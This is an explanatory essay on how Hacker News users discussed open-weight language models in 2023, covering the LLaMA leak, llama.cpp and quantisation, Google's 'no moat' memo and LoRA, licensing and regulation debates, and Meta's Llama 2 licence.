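# Hacker News on open-weight AI models in 2023: the LLaMA leak, the "no moat" memo and Llama 2

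## The LLaMA leak and how Hacker News received it

In 2023 the users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued at length about language models that people could run on their own machines. Three events prompted these arguments. In March somebody leaked LLaMA, a family of models from Facebook's parent company, Meta. In May a memo leaked from Google, and in July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Commenters disagreed about who would control such models, whether governments could regulate them, what counted as open and how much harm the models would cause.

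### What a model's weights are

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. The prediction depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions become good. The parameters' final values are the model's weights, which are stored in very large files. People who have these files can run the model without anyone's permission. Otherwise, they can use it only through its maker's servers, as with OpenAI's GPT-3, and the maker can refuse a request or close an account.

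They can also change the model by fine-tuning or quantising it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it is how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a short list of values, so the model fits in less memory but loses some accuracy.

### How Hacker News works

Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Users submit links or questions, other users vote them up, and the site orders its front page mainly by votes and age. Each submission has a thread of comments, with replies nested beneath the comments they answer. Readers vote on comments too, and popular ones tend to rise, but the site shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it. Other readers can see which comments rank higher, but not how many votes each received.

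Hacker News threads are good evidence of which arguments programmers were making on a given date and how other programmers answered them. They are not polls, because the voters are whoever happened to open the thread, and a few talkative users can write a good share of the comments. The number of comments measures how much people wrote, and they often write most where they disagree.

### From application form to laptop

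Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company described four sizes (7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters) under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta said these restrictions were "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

The models were worth applying for because they performed well for their size. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on far more text than was usual, because smaller models cost less to run after training. Their 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks.

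The application process restricted access to the files for a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link was to a torrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to others, so no single server holds the only copy. Someone then filed a pull request, or proposed edit, to add the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, called this "a totally cyberpunk move".

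Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes code as shawwn and comments on Hacker News as sillysaurusx, found the torrent too slow. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived. He told The Verge on 6 March that one of them contained the leaker's personal download link from Meta, and that the link still worked. He guessed that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its own list.

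On the night of 4 March, Presser published llama-dl, a short script that downloaded all four models directly from Meta. He noted in *llama-dl* that Meta had closed the link by 2:43 a.m. US Central time. By 3:58 he had copied everything to Cloudflare R2 and pointed the script there. Most storage firms charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, but R2 does not, so Presser, working from a basement during a party, could distribute the models to thousands of strangers without a huge bill.

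A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. On 20 March, in the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), an agent for Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to block access to llama-dl. The agent added that most of llama-dl's forks, the copies other users had made, also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

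Presser had doubted that Meta would risk its reputation by pursuing people who merely used a model it advertised as open. He was partly right. Meta asked GitHub to act against his account, but its notice named nobody who had only downloaded the files. The notice came seventeen days after the torrent, which GitHub could not remove. Presser's repository held a script, not the weights, so the takedown removed only a convenient way to get them.

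By then people no longer needed a data centre to use the model they had downloaded. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor. Gerganov (2023) wrote in *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++* that it "was hacked in an evening". He had tried only the smallest model and was not sure that the program worked correctly. It came without weights, and he told users to obtain the originals but did not say how.

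The program worked, and Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model running on his laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. A day later Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow for conversation, but the program attracted wide interest. On 5 April, when it was less than a month old, justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, counted 19,000 GitHub stars, the site's form of bookmark. The project lasted, and in February 2026 the company behind it joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as Willison (2026) reported in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*.

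### The memory arithmetic

Much of the excitement comes down to one multiplication. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in a machine's memory, and the space they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Meta distributed LLaMA at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. The download bears this out. The four models have 117.4 billion parameters between them, which at two bytes each makes 234.8 GB, and Presser measured 235.2 GB. With the exact parameter counts from Touvron and colleagues, the formula gives:

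| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 13.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 65.0 GB | 32.5 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 65.2 GB | 32.6 GB |

Everyone wanted Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor with up to 80 GB of memory. The largest LLaMA model does not fit on one at 16 bits per weight, and Presser had at first planned on a server with eight. At 8 bits, the weights take about 65 GB, leaving some 15 GB for the working memory the model needs to generate text. The Hacker News user MacsHeadroom reported running the 65-billion-parameter model this way on one rented A100 for $1.50 an hour, in a comment (item 35029766) that Presser copied into the introduction to llama-dl on 5 March.

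Training the same model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, according to Touvron and colleagues. That is roughly a million card-hours, or about $1.5 million at MacsHeadroom's rental price, before salaries and failed runs. After the leak, anyone with a couple of hours and enough disk space could download the trained model.

At 4 bits per weight, the model no longer needs a data centre. A round 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB, less memory than an ordinary laptop has. Gerganov's program reported a model size of 4,017 MB, or almost exactly 5 bits per weight. The program rounded the weights in blocks of 32, and the extra bit per weight comes from the 32-bit scaling number it stored with each block to record how large that block's values were. The program took 61 milliseconds per token, about 16 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Gerganov thought that the 65-billion model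 should in theory run on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. *llama.cpp 65B run* (manniru, 2023) reproduces another user's terminal log from 12 March, which shows someone doing this two days after the release.

Gerganov wrote that he did not yet know how much quantisation affected the text. MacsHeadroom judged the 8-bit output "at least as good as davinci", OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model. The published benchmarks make that believable. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-3's scores on seven tests of common-sense reasoning. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all seven, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat it on five. But they tested the models unquantised, and MacsHeadroom offered only an impression, without measurements. MacsHeadroom also thought it unfair to compare LLaMA with ChatGPT, because LLaMA continued a text and had not been trained to answer questions.

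### The March threads

The news reached Hacker News in a thread called "Facebook LLAMA is being openly distributed via torrents" (item 35007978), and a separate thread about llama-dl soon followed (item 35026902). The Hacker News comments quoted elsewhere that month were mostly reports from users who had got the model working. WithinReason asked it about the meaning of life, and Analytics India Magazine printed the reply. MacsHeadroom had it translate, tell jokes, write poems and write code that ran.

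Most early testers on Twitter had decided that LLaMA was a dud, but MacsHeadroom blamed their poor results on two settings. The temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and the repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse words it has just written. Presser came to much the same view after finding that Meta's sample code had no repetition penalty, though MacsHeadroom set the temperature fairly high and Presser thought Meta's default was already too high. This explanation changed Presser's mind about the model. He had doubted that LLaMA was up to OpenAI's standard when he published llama-dl, but by 6 March he thought it was "very close" to GPT-3.

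This tinkering drew in people from outside Hacker News. On the Julia programming language's forum, a user opened the discussion *LLaMA in Julia?* by noting that llama.cpp was getting a lot of attention on Hacker News. The user linked to a thread there about using LLaMA with an M1 Mac and proposed writing a Julia version.

In another thread, about running LLaMA on a CPU (item 35065796), one user called the torrent a "shortcut" rather than a leak. That is partly fair, because Meta had published the model's design and was already sending the files to strangers who filled in a form. But Meta also used the form to choose who received them. The torrent removed that check, and Meta would find it very hard to enforce the licence against someone at home with a laptop.

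It is harder to tell how much of the March discussion concerned danger. People copied comments out of these threads to help others run the model, so the copied comments don't show how many users were worried or what replies they got. The thread titles are slightly better evidence. One announces the torrent, and the other three are about downloading or running the model. Getting LLaMA to work was therefore probably a main interest of the forum in March, but the titles don't show that users were unconcerned about danger.

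The best-documented worries came from outside Hacker News. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it. Willison, though delighted to run LLaMA on his laptop, listed spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation among its likely uses. Presser, a Hacker News user, wrote on GitHub that he expected no wide-scale harm from LLaMA, though he conceded that free access to such models might become dangerous within ten years. His comment doesn't show what the forum thought.

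The next big topic on the forum was the Google memo "We Have No Moat", which became public on 4 May 2023 and argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold off open models for long. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and the Hacker News thread about it received 859 comments.

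## Whether open models put AI beyond regulation

### What the memo claimed

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI newsletter, published the Google memo on 4 May 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server. They had checked that it was genuine, and they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named the author in Fortune as Luke Sernau and dated the memo to early April. If that date is right, someone added to the memo later, because its timeline runs to 15 April.

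Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while hobbyists and university groups overtook them both. He called these outsiders "open source", although much of their work used Meta's leaked weights. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. A group of universities had made Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, for $300. People were running models on a Pixel 6 phone at five tokens a second. If that figure is right, it was about 130 times the speed of Anish Thite's attempt in March.

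He concluded that secrecy was pointless because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models, make it easier for outsiders to build on its work, and put more effort into models under 20 billion parameters. Google already gave away Chrome and Android and profited from owning the platforms that others built on.

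Sernau was giving business advice and proposed no laws. But he wrote that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", because anyone with a use Google prohibited could choose a freely available model instead. A government that regulates AI through AI companies would face the same problem.

### How LoRA made changes cheap

Many of the low prices in the memo depend on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, stored as two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the output becomes

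Wx + B(Ax).

A typical W in the smallest LLaMA model is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, so LoRA trains only 65,536 entries, 0.4% of that number. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, and users can add this product to W when training ends. It can change W in only eight independent directions, but that is often enough to teach a finished model a new style or task.

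Sernau put the reduction factor at "up to several thousand". For a square matrix, the factor is the width divided by twice the rank, which gives 256 here. A factor in the thousands requires a wider matrix or a lower rank. For example, GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 wide, so the factor at rank 2 is 3,072.

Training also needs memory for several extra numbers per adjusted weight, so LoRA avoids most of that memory use. A programmer named Eric Wang used it to fine-tune LLaMA within hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Applying rank-8 LoRA to two matrices in each of the smallest LLaMA's 32 layers produces 4.2 million trained numbers, which fit in a file of about 8 MB. People could share that file without sharing Meta's weights, and Sernau believed that Meta's licence therefore didn't cover it.

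### A lead or a moat

The memo's Hacker News thread is item 35813322, and the user teleforce still linked to it in late 2025. The comments discussed here come from other threads, so they don't include the forum's first reactions to the memo.

Around June 2023, behnamoh pointed out in *OpenAI does have a moat. Why do people think it doesn't?* that no other model came close to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The user crazygringo replied that a better product isn't a moat, because a moat has to stop competitors from catching up. This is a fair reading of Sernau, who admitted that Google's models were still slightly better but argued that nothing would keep them ahead. Whether OpenAI had a moat therefore depended on how long GPT-4's lead lasted, which couldn't be known in June.

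Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose software many open projects used, took a middle position the day after the leak. It thought the big companies' technical advantages were eroding but those in business and resources would stay.

### Altman's licences and the charge of capture

On 16 May, twelve days after the memo appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency that could issue and revoke licences, Altman agreed, according to Pirate Wires (2023).

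Hacker News commenters connected the memo's argument to the testimony, reasoning that if OpenAI had no moat, it would want the government to create one. One commenter imagined Microsoft persuading the government, decades earlier, to require a licence for building an operating system, which would have blocked Linux. Another expected open models to catch up within two years and thought OpenAI was frightened. A third called the proposal classic regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Usernames are missing from the copies of these comments, so one person may have written several of them.

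Some commenters disagreed. One asked what regulation could add when the computing power needed to compete with OpenAI was already a bigger barrier than any paperwork. Another thought that moats came from products and customer relationships, as Apple's and Oracle's did, and that the quality of free alternatives hardly mattered.

The charge was also common outside the forum. The technology blog Techdirt made it in the headline *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*.

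Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
2. Ordinary hardware can run them.
3. Adapting them costs very little.
4. Open models will soon match closed ones.
5. Licensing will therefore either fail or protect only the companies that already dominate.

The conclusion contains two conflicting complaints, that licences can't be enforced and that they would protect OpenAI from competitors. A licence that nobody can enforce can't keep those competitors out. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford study, treats the difficulty of enforcing licences separately from the advantage they might give incumbents.

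The commenter who brought up Linux answered that the models already released would soon be obsolete, and that a law against releasing weights without a licence could stop people from publishing their successors. That makes the charge of regulatory capture coherent, because a start-up with an office and investors is much easier to punish than an anonymous person sharing a torrent. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that governments can regulate new models, and so has to give up the claim that AI is beyond regulation.

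The best evidence for the commenters' suspicion about OpenAI's motives emerged three years later, in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Willison (2026) reproduced an email of 1 October 2022 in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. So Altman did think about how to deter competitors, but in this email he proposed to do it by giving a model away and did not mention licences.

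But Pirate Wires reported that Altman wanted the licences to cover large companies such as Google and OpenAI and to exempt smaller, open-source models. He later turned against compulsory approval altogether. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who noted that by May 2025 Altman was calling a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". TNW's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that in 2026 he was willing to let the government examine models before release but was lobbying against making this a condition of release. If OpenAI wanted licences as a moat, it gave up on them quickly. That may only reflect a change in the political mood in Washington, but a licensing law could favour incumbents whatever Altman intended.

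### Copies and computers

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that nobody can recall weights. Meta's takedown notice couldn't stop people from sharing the torrent, and Sernau thought prosecuting individuals was impractical. But the claim applies only to models that have already been released. Developers decide separately whether to release each new model, and a government can usually find them.

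The claim about ordinary hardware was true of LLaMA, but it no longer holds for the largest open models. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, ten times as much as the largest LLaMA. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and needs about 500 GB. Few people own a computer with that much fast memory, so most users of the largest open models rely on a hosting company, which a regulator can find. Smaller models still run on laptops and have improved a great deal, but they aren't the ones Altman proposed to license.

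In the 2025 discussion, teleforce compared running a leading model to running an email server, which few companies bother to do even though it takes far less equipment. Tepix replied that customers could easily switch between hosts, so margins would be thin. If so, hosting companies would have little protection from competitors, but regulators could still find them.

### Whether open models had caught up

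Sernau's evidence that open models were nearly as good as closed ones came largely from people and programs comparing the models' answers. GPT-4 judged Vicuna's answers, a method Sernau himself called "suspect". In more than half of comparisons, human judges preferred Koala, a Berkeley chatbot, to ChatGPT or had no preference.

Later that month, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed a flaw in such comparisons in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the judges often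 missed their factual mistakes. Gudibande's team concluded that open developers needed better base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning. Their findings undermine Sernau's forecast that many cheap updates would make up for a small model's size.

Others at the time rejected his conclusion too. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, titled his reply *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* (2023). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July that the memo was real but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

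Meta's release of Llama 2 that month gave Hacker News users a better base model to examine. In the thread, the user lappa started a discussion by posting scores on four tests: ARC (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (common sense), MMLU (57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats popular falsehoods).

| Test | Llama 1 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
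| ARC | 57.6 | 64.6 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | 84.3 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 63.4 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 59.0 |

The user redox99 replied that the MMLU figure for Llama 2 was wrong. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), gives 68.9. Both numbers may be correct, because lappa's label refers to the version Meta tuned for chat, while Meta's figure is for the base model. The base model is the fairer comparison with Llama 1, and it scored about one point below GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a programming test, Meta reported 29.9 for Llama 2, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4. Another user, gitgud, asked whether models might have seen the test questions in training, which would inflate any of these scores.

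In July 2023 the best open models were close to GPT-3.5 on some of these tests and well behind GPT-4 on all of them. In the same thread, famouswaffles attributed GPT-4's lead to scale and didn't expect anyone to train such an expensive model and give it away soon. Meta did so a year later with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that open models had taken 16 months to match the first GPT-4 and generally lagged by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch found an average lag of around three months. Both estimates show that closed models kept a lead and that it rarely lasted long, but they use different methods, so the gap didn't necessarily shrink by three-quarters.

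This is closer to Sernau's forecast than his critics expected, although he was wrong about the cause. The gap closed because well-funded companies trained new base models and published the weights, not because of cheap fine-tuning. Since 2025, the leading open models have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Hacker News users were still arguing about the memo in late 2025. When istjohn objected that teleforce was citing something two and a half years old, KeplerBoy replied that events since then had only proved it right. KeplerBoy thought that improvements had become smaller and that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would still be good enough. If a year-old model is good enough for most customers, a lead of a few months isn't worth much to them. But Sonnet is a closed model, so this doesn't show that open models had caught up.

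### Regulating training instead of copying

The strongest objection to the 2023 argument is that somebody has to pay for a base model. The $300 spent on Vicuna covered only the fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues counted 135,168 GPU-hours for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which comes to about $200,000 at the $1.50 an hour that MacsHeadroom paid. Fine-tuning therefore cost well under 1% of the total. Governments may be unable to control a $300 project, but they would find it much easier to notice a company assembling thousands of specialised chips. Altman made a similar point at the hearing, citing the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors to argue that global oversight is feasible (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). One Hacker News commenter had also suggested that a licence to buy or lease enough powerful chips "might just do the trick".

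The European Union based its AI Act of 2024 partly on this idea, and the Act regulates open models without trying to recall copies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Below that level, the Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

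But training keeps getting cheaper. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1, nearly four times the threshold. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters in use for each token and by the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or about a third of the threshold, for a model that competed with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek put the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, so the Act doesn't depend on this number alone. Still, one of the anonymous commenters in 2023 had expected a tenfold gain in efficiency to let developers manage without big technology companies, and that was a good guess.

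US regulators examined open weights but mostly did not restrict them. In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not yet to restrict them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) says that AI openness, once an obscure debate among scholars and programmers, has become a flashpoint in global policy.

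The government did exert control over some closed models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require a license. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

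Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers reached them through servers it controlled. Nobody can withdraw DeepSeek's weights, which are on disks all over the world. American licensing rules wouldn't stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing more. Washington could forbid American companies to host or use the weights. That ban would cover most commercial use, but not somebody running a smaller model at home.

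## Whether Llama 2 was open source, and why Meta released it

Like governments, a company that publishes a model's weights can set rules for their use, in its case through the licence. Hacker News users disagreed about Meta's conditions for Llama 2. Some argued over whether Meta could call the model open source, and others over what the company stood to gain by giving it away.

### The release and its licence

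On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and a version tuned for chat. Meta had also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back for lack of time to test its safety properly. Businesses could use the models for free, unlike the first LLaMA. Microsoft, the preferred partner for the release, offered the models on its cloud service, Azure. To get a copy, people filled in a form and waited for a link, which some Hacker News users received within minutes.

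Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Facebook that a more open ecosystem would bring more progress, "which is why we're open-sourcing Llama 2", as Fortune (2023) reported. But the licence contained two unusual terms:

- A company needed Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. Meta could refuse at its sole discretion.
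- Nobody could use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2.

A separate acceptable use policy ruled out some purposes altogether, including military and nuclear ones.

### Open source and open weights

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the Open Source Definition since the late 1990s. Under the definition, a licence must not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6).

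In the Hacker News thread about the release (item 36774627), nailer wrote that the user limit broke this definition and that Meta was "lying" when it called Llama 2 open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI reached the same conclusion about the licence but called Meta's claim only a "misstatement". The user limit discriminated against some companies, and the acceptable use policy discriminated against some purposes.

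OSI welcomed the release, but it wanted people to be able to use software without asking permission. It also argued that nobody can predict which uses will be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, and OSI objected even to its rule that users must obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

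Not everyone on Hacker News cared whether Llama 2 counted as open source. One user, amelius, wanted other projects to copy the clause, so that software would be free for everyone except very large companies, which would have to pay. When vorpalhex objected that such software would no longer be open source, amelius asked which mattered more, "some definition someone once made up" or sustainable funding, and offered to call it "FOSS*", after the abbreviation for free and open-source software.

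That is a reasonable argument for a different kind of licence, but making it means conceding nailer's point about the name. It also suits an unpaid maintainer better than Meta, which hardly needed the money. The definition is useful in practice because many open-source projects can't build on software whose licence isn't open source, as londones_explore told another user with a similar plan. Anyone who includes such software has to pass its restrictions on to their own users.

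Another objection was that Meta had published Llama 2's weights but not its training code and data. Open-source software comes with source code, the form in which programmers read and change it. A model's weights are easy to fine-tune but very hard to read, and nobody can reproduce them without the training code and data. When drexlspivey asked whether critics really expected Meta to publish those too, valine replied, "Yes, that would be amazing." The user brucethemoose2 doubted that anyone could make a fully open model from two trillion tokens of text, given the licences on the text. In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, came close when it released OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than two trillion tokens, with its training code and data. Publishing the data did not settle who held the copyright in it.

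OSI took up this problem in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Besides an open licence, the definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data itself. Llama falls short on the licence, the training code and the information about data. During the drafting, a participant in *Case-in-Point*, a thread on OSI's forum, judged Llama "not even close" and listed what Meta would still have to publish.

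So nailer was right, and "open-weight" describes Llama 2 better than "open source". Llama 2 was still much more open than GPT-4, but a more open licence was possible. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had already put its Falcon models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. andreyk, whose company used language models, had found that Falcon was the only model licensed for commercial use that came close to ChatGPT.

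### Who needed Meta's permission

The user limit affected very few companies. Apple and Google were far above it. Being refused a license would have mattered little to Google, since Meta itself rated Google's PaLM 2 above Llama 2 in its paper. Apple had no public language model, so stu2b50 thought it was the more likely target.

Social networks were another possibility. In *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) noted that Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users that year, just above the limit, and that analysts projected 834 million for TikTok. Both would have had to ask a direct competitor for permission.

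The user nl thought that Firefox would need permission to include Llama 2, but the license required this only for products with more than 700 million users, and Firefox had fewer. jlokier worked out that 700 million people were about 8.75% of the world's population, while the highest estimate of Firefox's market share was 7.69%. Even if everyone on Earth used a browser, Firefox would have only about 615 million users.

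A start-up that passed 700 million users later could also keep using Llama 2. The licence's limit applied only to user numbers for June 2023, so, as rahimnathwani pointed out, a growing company would need permission only for later versions. Neither Instagram nor WhatsApp had 700 million users when Facebook decided to buy it. The wording is less clear about what would happen if Google bought a small company after the release, because the start-up would have qualified in June 2023 but Google would not.

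The clause also did not restrict OpenAI, the most obvious rival. As minimaxir observed, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, well below the limit. Microsoft was well above it, but Meta made Microsoft its partner. The clause therefore let Meta decide which of the largest companies could use the model, and on what terms.

One of those terms was probably payment. In the thread, cheeseface guessed that Meta wanted cloud providers to pay for selling Llama 2 as a service. Zuckerberg more or less confirmed this on an earnings call eight days after the release, when he said that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should share their revenue with Meta if they resold the model. He didn't expect this to bring in much money soon.

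### Whether Meta could control the outputs

Developers had already trained cheap chatbots on ChatGPT's answers, and the ban on using outputs was obviously meant to stop competitors from doing the same with Llama 2. But anothernewdude called the clause pointless because a user could publish Llama 2's answers, and somebody who had never accepted the licence could then train a model on them.

This objection is mostly right. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so Meta would need some other claim against a stranger who found the text online. A copyright claim would have been weak, because the US Copyright Office had announced in March 2023 that it would not register text generated entirely by a machine. Meta could try to argue that the outputs were derivative works of its model, but anothernewdude pointed out that, by the same reasoning, the model might derive from every book and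 web page in its training data, and Meta would owe their authors a great deal.

Someone who accepted the licence and passed outputs to a colleague to train a rival model might still be in breach of the clause. It would probably deter a large company with a legal department but not a hobbyist, and Meta would have trouble detecting a breach by either. The user visarga thought the question hardly mattered, because people who wanted synthetic training data preferred to get it from GPT-4.

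Meta dropped the ban a year later but kept the 700-million limit. The Llama 3.1 licence let developers train other models on the model's outputs, provided that the name of any they released began with "Llama".

### Complements and competitors

Hacker News users began arguing about Meta's motives before it released Llama 2. In June 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta planned to let companies make money from its next model. In the thread on that report (item 36360452), one user wrote that Facebook wasn't acting out of kindness. This user expected profits to go to Nvidia, which sold the chips, and to companies with popular products, while companies that trained models and sold access to them would become interchangeable. Another thought the release would hurt Google, because people could build competing search engines with a free model. A third predicted that Meta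 would change the terms once enough developers depended on it. Someone also expected Llama 2 to be fully free and open-source software, which proved wrong within weeks. The available copy of the thread omits usernames and most replies, so it doesn't show how many people held each view.

In July, the user whimsicalism described the release as a perfect case of "commoditize your complement", a strategy that the programmer and writer Joel Spolsky named in 2002. Two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. el_nahual gave the example of hotels and restaurants, since people may take more holidays if the food is free. A hotel owner therefore gains when restaurant meals become a commodity, a product so cheap and interchangeable that nobody earns much from it.

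But el_nahual didn't think Meta was doing this, because there was no evidence that cheaper language models made people want more social media. Another user, raincole, suspected that people would want less of it once it was full of machine-generated text. In el_nahual's view, Meta was commoditising its competition, so that no rival could get a monopoly on language models and use it to win elsewhere. The user whimsicalism accepted the correction.

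The correction was good, but it left out that nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertisers, not users. As austhrow743 pointed out, cheap language models could be a complement to advertising even if they made social media slightly worse. A small shop that can produce twenty versions of an ad for almost nothing may well buy more advertising.

Still, this doesn't explain why Meta published the weights. It could have given advertisers a free writing tool and kept the model private, which would have helped its own advertising business without helping Google's. El_nahual's explanation fits the release better. It also fits the licence, since both disputed terms limited what competitors could do with the model. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly told Robison that a capable free model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price.

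Zuckerberg had another reason, which neither side of the exchange discussed. Slashdot's *Meta Wants Companies To Make Money Off Its Open-Source AI* reports that he told stock analysts in April 2023 that Meta could use outsiders' improvements in its own consumer and advertising products. This was credible because Gerganov had got LLaMA running on a laptop in March, at no cost to Meta. The model was an input to Meta's products, and Meta wanted volunteers to make it cheaper. Meta also had less to lose than its rivals. The NZ Herald noted that Meta had no large cloud business through which to sell AI to other companies, and that it hoped for the kind of influence that Android gives Google over phones.

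### What Meta did next

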